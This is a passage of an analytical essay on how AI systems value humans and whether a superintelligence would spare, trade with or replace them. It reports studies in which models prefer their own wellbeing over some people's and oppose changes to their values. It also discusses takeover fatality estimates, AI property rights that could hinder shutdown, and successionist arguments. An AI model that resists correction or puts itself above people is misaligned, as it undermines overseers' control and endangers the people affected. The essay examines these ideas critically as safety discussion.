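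So these models may have favoured humans over pigs because humans are cleverer, which is the more worrying explanation. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only six medicine dilemmas and they drew attention to mental capacity. Jotautaitė and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models would have given as much weight to an obviously irrelevant trait if the question had stressed that instead. Someone who would give the last dose of medicine to the cleverer patient also doesn't necessarily think that clever beings may farm less clever ones. On a standard speciesism questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, the models scored lower than people, averaging between 1.8 and 3.3 compared with about 3.6.

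### How GPT-4o valued people and AIs

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested more directly how models weigh humans against AIs. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, and each model had to pick the one it preferred by replying "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, so that a model that always replied "A" would count as indifferent.

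From the replies, they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two averages are equal. Larger models fitted the formula better. The largest had circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time.

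The researchers varied the quantity N of each good and fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to calculate how much of one good the model rated as equal to a given amount of another. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain people. By the same method, it rated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

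These exchange rates can make a mild preference look extreme. If two goods have the same *a*, the rate between them is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a, which becomes very large when *a* is small, meaning that quantity has little effect on the model's choices. Suppose *a* is 0.3, the gap between the two values of *b* is 0.7, and every outcome has a variance of 1. The model would then choose one unit of the first good over one unit of the second only 69% of the time, but the exchange rate would be about ten to one. A model can therefore appear willing to sacrifice ten people for one when it has only a slight preference and its choices depend little on the number of people.

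In the same study, larger models also tended to be more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which is reassuring. But they were more opposed to having their values changed too, which is worrying because preserving one's values is one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the models' preferences also guided their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility slightly more than 60% of the time. The preferences clearly predicted the answers to some extent, but the test compares the models' statements only with their other statements, not with their actions.

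A model's words can differ greatly from its actions. Claude 4's safety training, for example, was adequate for chat but failed when the model had tools and a task, so a questionnaire might have missed the problem entirely. A questionnaire can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing doesn't establish that it would harm an American to protect itself, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist attempts to change their values.

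Questionnaires are therefore better evidence of what models have absorbed from human writing than of what they will do. Realistic tests and real incidents are more informative, but they too involve AI systems that people can still switch off. Nobody can safely test how an AI behaves once it is more powerful than everyone else, so forecasts have to rely on the behaviour of weaker systems.

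## Whether a superintelligence would spare humans

An AI powerful enough to do as it liked might leave people alive even if its developers had failed to give it goals that people share, perhaps because it cared slightly about humans or had something to gain from dealing with them. Some of the researchers who most fear AI have argued at length about whether people would die in such a case, though they mostly agree that people would lose control of their future. Mountain gorillas, for example, have survived human dominance but have no say in where people draw the boundaries of the national parks.

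### The price of sunlight

Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people as it uses resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he describes an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which freezes Earth. Skeptics often reply that the Solar System is so large that the AI could easily leave a gap for Earth.

The gap would be small. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and sunlight at Earth's distance d from the Sun spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore receives a fraction R²/4d² of the Sun's light. With a radius of 6,370 km and a distance of 150 million km, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

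People give up a much larger share of what they have for other species. *Financing Nature* (Deutz et al., 2020) estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion a year on conserving biodiversity, or about 0.15% of world income. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, a share roughly three million times smaller. If people gave up only that share of their income, the world's conservation budget would be about $50,000 a year.

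Some of the real budget goes to protecting water supplies, fisheries and tourism rather than animals for their own sake. But even if only a thousandth of it were spent out of concern for animals, that would still be a share about three thousand times as large as Earth's share of the sunlight. However, Deutz and colleagues also estimated that governments spent between $270 billion and $540 billion a year on subsidies that damage biodiversity, so people can pay for a lot of conservation because they care about animals and still do them more harm than good.

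Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's energy, but that share is nearly nine thousand times as much as people now use. An AI that always had a use for more energy would notice the loss if it left that sunlight to humans.

### Whether an AI would care slightly

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, answered Soares in the comments. He thinks an AI takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, during which some galaxies would move permanently out of reach because the universe is expanding. But he estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of human income is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on all sorts of causes, including the good treatment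 of fictional characters. So even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could be enough for an AI to spare them.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* reprints a longer exchange between the two. Christiano estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind. Kindness on this scale takes so few resources that natural selection hardly acted against it. Developers also train AI on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward it for seeming kind, though it is uncertain how much of this kindness an AI would keep once in charge.

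Christiano takes seriously the counterargument that later training might remove an AI's kindness if being kind sometimes lowers its score. Evolution had little time to act on humans after they became clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He thinks the argument works only if kindness really is a disadvantage in training. He accepts that the chance of kindness could be about 50% or somewhat lower, but says that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

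Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has tried to put numbers on each step. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that about half of all people would die if misaligned AI took over, and that there would be a 25% chance of extinction. The 25% has three parts:

- 15% from the side effects of industrial growth
- 5% from the takeover itself, for instance if killing people made it more likely to succeed
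- 4% from an AI that specifically wanted people dead or drastically changed.

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give a chance of about 70% that a small motive would exist and work. The 85% includes some exotic possibilities, such as aliens who would compensate the AI for preserving humans. One reader put the chance of even a little concern, for all such reasons combined, at no more than 10% to 15%. If the reader is right, the 70% falls to around 10%, and most people would probably die. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His figures are useful mainly for showing how much the chance of survival depends on a single number that nobody knows how to measure.

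### Why a low price may not help

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a low price is not a reason to buy something. The luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky was writing, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He also couldn't pay that much for everything anyone might want, because his money would run out before he had paid for three billion things.

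Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large Solar System to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. In his view, whether a superintelligence would spare humans depends almost entirely on whether it cares about them, rather than on the size of the Solar System.

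Readers commenting on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* pointed out that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Humanity also wouldn't be asking for a gift, because it already has the sunlight and wants to keep it. These are fair criticisms of the example, but they don't make the argument from size work. Arnault gives to causes he cares about, so an AI that cared about nothing human would still have no reason to let sunlight reach Earth. Christiano's argument avoids this problem because he first claims that an AI might well care slightly about humans, and only then relies on how little of its resources sparing them would take.

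An AI that cared slightly about people could also spare their lives without leaving them much of a future. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that scores killing a living human at −1, a star for its own use at +1,000, and a star for people to use at +10. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would delay its expansion to avoid killing them. But it would never let people have a star that it could use itself.

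### Kindness that people might not want

Soares accepts that an AI which devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way" might give them an enjoyable future, but he doubts that it would find that way. If it simply granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. It would also have to decide what a baby wants, and whether the baby should grow up.

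Soares also doesn't think humans are kind in the sense Christiano means. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend the $5 on helping the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship, which they never asked for. An AI might similarly prefer an improved version of humanity. Soares thinks most kinds of slight concern for people would end with the people dead, though he isn't sure he would go above 90% confidence.

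The way people treat pets supports part of this. People often love their dogs, but they also neuter them and have bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Dogs can't object in words, though, and Christiano replied that someone who wanted to help a creature would normally stop if it said it hated the help. An AI could ask people what they wanted, which is a good reason to expect its kindness to go better than Soares fears. This is less reassuring if the AI could also change what people say they want.

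Some commenters worried more about an AI that cared about humans in the wrong way than about one that didn't care, because the first might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. Even Christiano's hopeful case leaves people dependent on the AI. He thinks handing over control would probably be a serious and irreversible mistake even if nobody died.

### Trading with ants

An AI that cared nothing for people might still want something they could provide. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky explains this with two imaginary countries, which need the following hours of work:

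| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia gives up 22.5 buns to make ten hot dogs, which take it six hours, while Sylvania gives up only 15. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. If each country wants 30 of each item and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. In the same way, a superintelligence could be better than people at every task and still gain by leaving some tasks to them.

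A common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don’t trade with ants* that this is because people can't talk to them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing off other insects or carrying glue into cracks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. But nobody can offer ants this deal, or even tell them that they will get a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house, though both sides would gain.

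Grace concludes that the comparison with ants fails in the most important respect, because AI can talk to people. She admits that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, since ants can do things that people can't. But she thinks even an unskilled creature can sometimes offer something, if only by moving out of the way.

This is a good correction to the slogan, but it gives people less protection than it seems to. Riders can communicate with horses, and shepherds with sheepdogs, well enough to get work out of them, but the animals don't negotiate their terms. If a superintelligence offered to spare people who moved out of its way, they would also need somewhere to go, and the offer would be closer to an eviction than a sale.

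### What happened to the horses

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) examines why Ricardo's principle did not protect draft horses from being replaced by tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers sold many of the unwanted horses for slaughter.

Trade can be worthwhile for people without paying them enough to live on. A human body uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day. If a machine could do a person's best day's work with one kilowatt-hour, an AI would pay the person no more than that, because it could do the work itself with the same energy. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage would still be correct, since even half a kilowatt-hour in wages is better than nothing, but the person would starve. Horses were in this position when their hay cost more than their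 work was worth.

A person whose labour was worthless could still live on the income from a field or shares they owned. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* therefore argues instead that horses never traded with anyone. In Ricardo's theory, both parties own themselves and can refuse a bad deal. A horse couldn't refuse, and it owned neither its labour nor its pasture. A dictator who conquered Portugal and forced its people to make wine might still have divided the work efficiently, but the Portuguese need not have benefited.

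Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Europeans who took land from Native Americans. Peaceful trade could have made both sides richer, but the settlers often wanted the land more than anything else its owners could sell them, and they had the power to take it. Soares adds that an AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Today's horses fit Christiano's argument better than Ricardo's. The United States now has between six and seven million horses, more than in 1960, and their owners keep most of them for pleasure. So being liked has protected horses better than being useful did. But their owners still decide where they live and whether they breed.

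### Legal rights for AI

If trade depends on secure property, perhaps people could establish secure property rights by law before AI becomes dominant. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), proposes letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, so that the systems have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein don't base the proposal on whether AI can suffer, and they think AI probably needs no political rights.

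At present an AI is its owner's property. The owner can take whatever it earns, break any promise made to it, and delete it. An AI with goals of its own would expect people to switch it off or retrain it, so the threat of punishment would add little. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does:

| Human choice | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
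|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Leave AI alone | humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because no one would be left to sue the side that broke it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals would give each side more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so both would have a reason to keep the peace.

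The model leaves out discounting, meaning that people and AIs may value a gain less the longer they have to wait for it. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000, so attacking is always better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. That condition is easy to meet if the two sides make a deal every day, since it allows a discount of about 20% a year, but hard to meet if they deal once a year.

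They support the model with evidence from human affairs. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results suggest that trade can promote peace between people, but neither group in these cases was hundreds of times more capable than the other.

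Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if people had nothing left to offer. An AI might buy land or minerals from people for a while, but once it had bought what it wanted, it would keep trading only if it valued their labour. They think human labour, such as delicate manual work, could stay valuable for much longer than many expect. This could hold for a long time with the moderately powerful AI they mainly discuss, but it is much less likely to hold with a superintelligence that could build machines with better hands than ours.

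Giving AI rights could also make dangerous AI harder to stop. *Against Coercion*, published in November 2026, argues that AI should have inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) reports the worry that such rights would outlaw switching off an AI that was getting out of control. It replies that human rights often conflict and courts know how to balance them, so an AI could have a right to due process without a right to stay switched on regardless of what it did. This seems workable as long as the courts can enforce their decisions against the AI.

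A superintelligence powerful enough to ignore the courts would need another reason to respect human property. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AIs would want a shared legal order partly for protection against one another. But they could respect one another's property and not people's. A commenter on Soares's post observed that the colonial powers constantly fought each other and still conquered much of the world.

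Even if everyone obeyed the law, an AI that earned more than people did, year after year, could buy most of the world's land, companies and computers. People might live comfortably on the proceeds, but they would no longer decide much about the future.

### AI as a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who has compared humanity's prospects with a chicken's, suggested in 2025 that developers should try to make AI care about people as a mother cares for her baby. He told a conference in Las Vegas on 12 August that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Hinton expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, as Fortune China (2025) reported, so he doesn't think people can remain in charge by being stronger. He knows of only one case in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one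 control it, that of a mother and her baby.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes this as a reversal of the usual picture, with people as the baby rather than the boss. The AI would have to care about people far more than Christiano has in mind. An AI that cared only slightly might spare people when that required almost no sacrifice, whereas a mother will make large sacrifices for her child. Greenblatt thinks strong concern could save many of the people who would otherwise die in a takeover, when sparing them might require a significant sacrifice.

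The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, told CNN that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to make their own choices. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI, preferred the idea of people and AI working together. Both objections are about control. A baby can influence its mother, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. Babies also grow up, and most transhumanists want humanity to do the same rather than be looked after forever.

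A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to build a mother's love into an AI, as Hinton admitted. Mothers evolved strong feelings for their babies because the babies carry their genes. Most mothers care much more about their own children than about other people's, and an AI's nearest equivalent to a child might be its successor rather than the people who made it. So the proposal describes a good result of alignment without explaining how to achieve it. It might still help developers choose what to aim for, since an AI that merely obeyed might stop obeying once it could.

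Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, use a shepherd as their model instead. A shepherd feeds the sheep, protects them from wolves and sometimes kills one. To pass their proposed test, an AI would have to look after weaker agents, control them, use them for its own ends and be able to justify its actions. The comparison is a useful warning that care and exploitation can go together, since a flock may survive for centuries under good shepherds even if few of its sheep die of old age.

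### Leaving Earth

A superintelligence might find it easier to leave Earth than to kill people, since most of the Solar System's energy and materials are elsewhere. Soares replies that an indifferent AI could mine the asteroids and use Earth as well. He recalls, without having checked the figure recently, that burning the living things on a square metre of Earth releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would release only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, and it could be done only once. Christiano reasonably calls this gain a rounding error.

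He thinks people are more likely to die from the side effects of industry. Human energy use now releases about 20 terawatts of heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry drew its energy from fusion or from collectors in space, its heat would match the absorbed sunlight after fewer than thirteen doublings. That would take less than thirteen years at one doubling a year, or about a year at one a month. Earth would then have to give off twice as much heat as it does now. Because the heat a planet gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, Earth would warm by about 50°C.

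An AI with some concern for people could stop earlier or move its industry into space, so Christiano and Greenblatt think sparing humans would mainly delay it. Greenblatt also warns that very slight concern might not save the planet. The AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or turn them into uploads, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person wouldn't agree to it, even after thinking it over.

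A delay of a few days hardly matters to an AI that has no rivals, but it could determine which of several competing AIs gets most of the resources. Christiano thinks fighting between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

An AI might instead want so little that it leaves people alone. Yudkowsky doubts that this would protect them for long. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build more until it had one that kept working.

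An AI that left humans behind would still have a reason to worry about them. Soares points out that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all. Christiano thinks a powerful AI could make the danger negligible using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and another commenter argued that it would have enough resources to assign several AI guards to every person. If Christiano and the commenter are right, the AI could leave and let people live, but it would probably keep them under guard and decide what technology they could build.

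## What the human record implies about how the strong should treat the weak

Most people would think it monstrous for a superintelligence to farm humans or clear them off their land. Many of these people eat chicken, and critics accuse them of inconsistency, because if greater intelligence entitles humans to use animals, it should also entitle a superintelligence to use humans.

### The charge of inconsistency

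The charge has three premises:

1. Humans may use other animals for their own purposes because humans are far more intelligent.
2. If far greater intelligence gives one kind of being the right to use another, it does so for every kind of being.
3. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than humans.

So a superintelligence would have the right to use humans for its own purposes.

This argument is about rights and doesn't predict what a machine will do, since a machine could harm people without having a right to. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. A superintelligence is by definition far more intelligent than humans, and a reason that justifies how humans act ought to justify the same from other beings in the same position. The weakest premise is therefore that intelligence gives humans a right over animals.

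The argument comes from animal ethics. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that animals matter because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason. Peter Singer made this idea famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he asked why greater intelligence should entitle humans to exploit animals when it doesn't entitle one human to exploit another. When the argument is applied to AI, humans are in the weaker position, and the question becomes why greater intelligence should entitle an AI to exploit them.

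In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy could rank above people as people think they rank above animals. He described three levels of moral status. Beings at the highest level may not be sacrificed for anyone else's sake. Those at the middle level may be sacrificed only for beings above them, and those at the lowest level may be sacrificed for others at their own level or above.

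People usually assume that they have the highest moral status. Nozick pointed out that a middle status would fit their moral experience almost equally well, because they have never met a being above them. The two views differ only in cases involving such a being. So the strong feeling that nobody may sacrifice a human for others is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would be morally permitted to do.

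Nozick also imagined aliens who pass through every human stage of moral development in childhood and then through fourteen more. They say they can see from the last stage that people may be sacrificed for them, but that people are too primitive to follow the reasoning. A superintelligence could make the same claim, and nobody could check it. Nozick replied that a later stage isn't always better, since senility also comes after maturity.

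He also warned that an argument from consistency can't show which of two conflicting views to drop. Suppose you enjoy swinging a baseball bat, but the only place to do it is where a cow's head is in the way. Most people would say you should find some other exercise. If you see no difference between this and killing a cow because you like beef, you could either give up beef or decide that it's all right to swing the bat. Likewise, someone could answer the charge of inconsistency by agreeing that it would be acceptable for machines to farm people, though hardly anybody does.

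### A threshold that people already meet

Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) offers a more attractive response. On this view, moral status has a threshold. Any being that can reason about what to do, hold others to account and think of itself as having a future is a person, and all persons have the same status, even if some have more of these abilities than others. Similarly, a racing driver may pass a driving test by a wide margin but gets the same licence as everyone else.

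If Buchanan is right, a superintelligence would be at most another person, and the charge fails. Humans are above the threshold for personhood and animals are below it, so humans could have rights over animals that no machine would have over humans. Buchanan's view also fits how people treat each other, since few conclude that people who are much more rational matter more.

Nozick suggested that the ability to guide one's life by some overall idea of how one wants to live might mark such a line. A chicken presumably can't do this. A superintelligence might do it far better than any human, but a human's plans would still matter to that human.

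It is hard to set a threshold of mental capacity that protects every human but excludes other animals. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody proposes doing this to a human whose mental capacities are no higher than the chimpanzee's, even to save several people. A threshold low enough to include all humans would probably also include chimpanzees and perhaps pigs.

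A defender of the threshold could say that these humans are protected because they belong to the human species, but a machine could then favour its own kind on the same grounds. McMahan also finds it odd to need a biologist to settle a question about moral status. So the threshold works as a reply to the charge for most humans, but it leaves out some of the people who most need protection.

### A status above personhood

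There might be another threshold above us. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same abilities wouldn't raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler abilities that animals have, and something equally new might emerge from ours. One of his examples is a being that could directly experience other people's feelings while thinking about them from its own point of view, which might make it a better moral agent than someone with ordinary empathy. He says the belief that all the important thresholds lie below us "seems too congenial to be true", but admits his speculations prove nothing.

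The philosopher Nicholas Agar also thinks beings with a higher status than persons are possible. He concludes that people should avoid creating them, because ordinary people might then be sacrificed for their sake. This argument against superintelligence is unusual because it would apply even if the machine behaved perfectly.

A higher status might make less difference than it sounds. McMahan supposes, for the sake of argument, that it is permissible to kill one innocent person if this is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. He suggests that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons might justify killing one ordinary person, while it might take 1,100 or 2,000 ordinary people to justify killing one supra-person. On these numbers, humans would lose a little of their protection but would still have far more than chickens, which people kill for food.

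Things look worse for humans if only the total amount of happiness matters. Nozick described "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose, so a strict utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to them. A superintelligence with enormously intense feelings might be such a monster. Nozick took this as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems right. The argument also depends on the capacity for happiness rather than on intelligence, because a brilliant machine that felt nothing would gain no happiness.

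In some emergencies, a being's greater abilities might weaken its claim to be helped. An AI with backup copies, for example, loses much less when its hardware burns than a person trapped in the same fire does.

### Changing how people treat animals

Many philosophers accept the charge and conclude that people should treat animals better. Nozick thought that the pleasure Americans get from eating animals doesn't justify eating them. McMahan says the difference between a meal with meat and one without it is trivial.

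Some people reply that farming is good for farm animals because they would otherwise never have existed. Nozick answered by imagining a couple who have had as many children as they are allowed. They propose to have one more and eat it at the age of three, or twenty-three, and argue that the child would otherwise not exist. This does not excuse them, because once the child exists, it has claims even against the people who made it for that purpose. The same answer would apply to a machine that bred humans for its own use.

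In *The Antispeciesist Revolution* (2012), David Pearce, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, argues against what he calls the dimmer-switch model, the view that more intelligent beings are more conscious and therefore matter more. He says the most intense human experiences, such as agony and terror, depend on evolutionarily old parts of the brain that other mammals share, while doing mathematics hardly feels like anything. A pig may therefore suffer as much as a toddler. If he is right, greater intelligence gives neither humans nor machines an extra claim to consideration.

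Pearce thinks equally strong interests should count equally. He doesn't think this makes all animals equal, because a mosquito's interests may be weaker than a pig's, and it could then matter much less. He wants factory farms closed without waiting for meat grown from cells, and he would also help wild animals. He estimates that health care for every free-living elephant might cost two or three billion dollars a year.

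People can avoid the inconsistency without going that far by accepting that the strong shouldn't do great harm to the weak for a small gain. This principle would rule out most factory farming but still allow killing rats that spread plague. It would also forbid a superintelligence from freezing the Earth to gain less than a billionth of the Sun's light. It seems easier to defend than any exact ranking of species, but it wouldn't protect people from a machine with a great deal to gain, so they would want rights as well.

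### The Meta-Golden Rule

I. J. Good is supposed to have proposed a rule for how the strong should treat the weak. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) calls it the Meta-Golden Rule and paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". In the notes, Vinge says he clearly remembers hearing of the rule in the 1960s but can't find where Good stated it.

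In *The Chief Entities*, a revision of a 1969 article, Good (1980) speculated that old and immensely intelligent beings run the galaxy and keep humanity in a kind of zoo. He thought people shouldn't complain, since "it is better to live on a preserve than in a jungle". He was less hopeful about human behaviour, and expected that humans would want to destroy most of any machine-like creatures they found on the far side of the Moon and thought dangerous, keeping a few for research. He thought fear of retaliation would probably decide such matters more than ethics would, until people reached "cosmic maturity".

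Following the ordinary golden rule often benefits you, because the person you treat well today may be able to help you tomorrow. The Meta-Golden Rule lacks this benefit, because a chicken can't reward you for kindness, and a superintelligence that could reward you would gain nothing by doing so. Vinge called the rule a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

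Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that a superintelligence might expect to meet something stronger than itself one day, such as its own successor, and treat humans well in the hope of similar treatment. Van Belle calls this "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. He is highly confident that it is a principle such an AI might hold, though he says there is no empirical evidence for any of his principles.

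A simple calculation shows when it would pay. Suppose an AI leaves humans a small share of everything it controls, and hopes that a successor controlling *k* times as much will leave it the same share. Let *p* be the chance that the successor comes along, learns what the AI did and returns the kindness. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and doesn't mind waiting, sparing humans pays whenever

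*p* × *k* > 1

The size of the share doesn't matter, because it changes the sacrifice and the reward in the same proportion. If the successor is a thousand times richer, a greater than one-in-a-thousand chance of the reward makes sharing worthwhile.

But *p* might be almost zero. The successor would have complete power over the old AI and would gain nothing by rewarding it, unless the successor feared a successor of its own. A being that knew it was the last and strongest would have no selfish reason to follow the rule. The one before it could foresee this and would have no such reason either, and so on down to humans. This reasoning fails if no being can be sure it is the strongest, which is plausible in a universe that might contain aliens. An AI might also suspect that the world it had conquered was a test run by its makers.

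But a superintelligence would have more reliable ways to protect itself than a reputation for being kind to humans. It could prevent anyone else from building a rival, and it could try to ensure that any successor it built was loyal. Fear of something stronger therefore gives it some reason to spare people, but probably a weak one.

People have even less to gain by treating chickens well in order to impress a future AI. It would work only if the AI already cared how humans had behaved, or had learned from their example. Vinge instead suggested that if people managed to follow the rule, this might be evidence about "the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". Christiano reasons similarly when he treats human kindness as evidence about AI. But being kind in order to produce that evidence would not in itself make a future AI any kinder.

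The Meta-Golden Rule makes better sense as a principle of fairness. Someone who didn't know whether they would be born as a chicken, a human or a machine would have good reason to want everybody to follow it. Vinge returned to it at the end of his essay as a glimpse of the ethics that might suit a world of very unequal minds.

### Whether replacement would be bad

Successionists, who would accept AI taking humanity's place, can also appeal to fairness between species. If humans aren't special, perhaps it doesn't matter whether the beings who come next are human.

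In *Doing the Most Good*, Singer (2015) observes that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans. He thinks it may prove good overall, if human lives are good enough to make up for the suffering people have inflicted on animals and if life improves for both humans and animals. Similarly, he says that replacing humanity with another form of conscious intelligent life would not be catastrophic in itself, "impartially considered". Even if the machines killed everyone, he says, the deaths would be a very small part of what philosophers such as Bostrom think would be lost if intelligent life from Earth died out.

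The calculation depends on how long the future lasts. If eight billion people at a time lived for 80 years each, for a billion years, there would be about 100 million billion lives. The people alive today are fewer than one in ten million of these. If conscious machines lived all the later lives equally well, a utilitarian would count the killing of everyone alive today as a tiny loss.

Derek Shiller went further in a 2017 paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He argued that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if doing so requires a fairly small sacrifice. In his view, if they could design artificial beings with better lives than humans have, they should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. They could do this without killing anyone by no longer having children.

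Many people would find even that an enormous sacrifice, so Shiller's condition about sacrifice may not hold. Where replacement does involve killing, a good future doesn't excuse it. Nozick asked whether a utilitarian could object to someone who painlessly murders a person and immediately creates another who is just as happy. Total happiness stays the same, but the victim has still lost their life. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that killing everyone who gets in the way of your vision for the future "sounds like supervillain behavior".

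The successors might also feel nothing. Soares tells a parable in which an AI burns every human for fuel, spreads through space and fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows. The puppets are vaguely human-shaped and their speeches are all different, but neither they nor the AI have any feelings, so the shows have no audience. Someone who only wanted the future to be intelligent and complex would have to call this a success.

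People may not know in advance whether the machines are conscious. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) expects people to build AI that might be a person or might fall far short of one. If they treat it as a person, they may sacrifice real human interests for something without interests worth the sacrifice, but if they don't, they may do it a terrible wrong. Replacing humanity with machines would be the largest possible sacrifice of human interests, and it would be irreversible.

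Suppose machine lives would be twice as good as human ones, but there is only a 40% chance that machines feel anything. Replacing humans would then have 80% of the expected value of a human future, so even a utilitarian should reject it. An enthusiast could reply that there might be a million times as many machines, so even a very small chance that they feel would justify replacement. But there would still be reason to find out first whether they do, because a century's delay would lose little of a future lasting a billion years.

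People may also be entitled to care more about their own kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans, and thought a human could reasonably side with humanity. Schwitzgebel, by contrast, calls it "noxious bigotry" to deny AI friends and family equal status merely because of their species, if they are like us in every way that matters.

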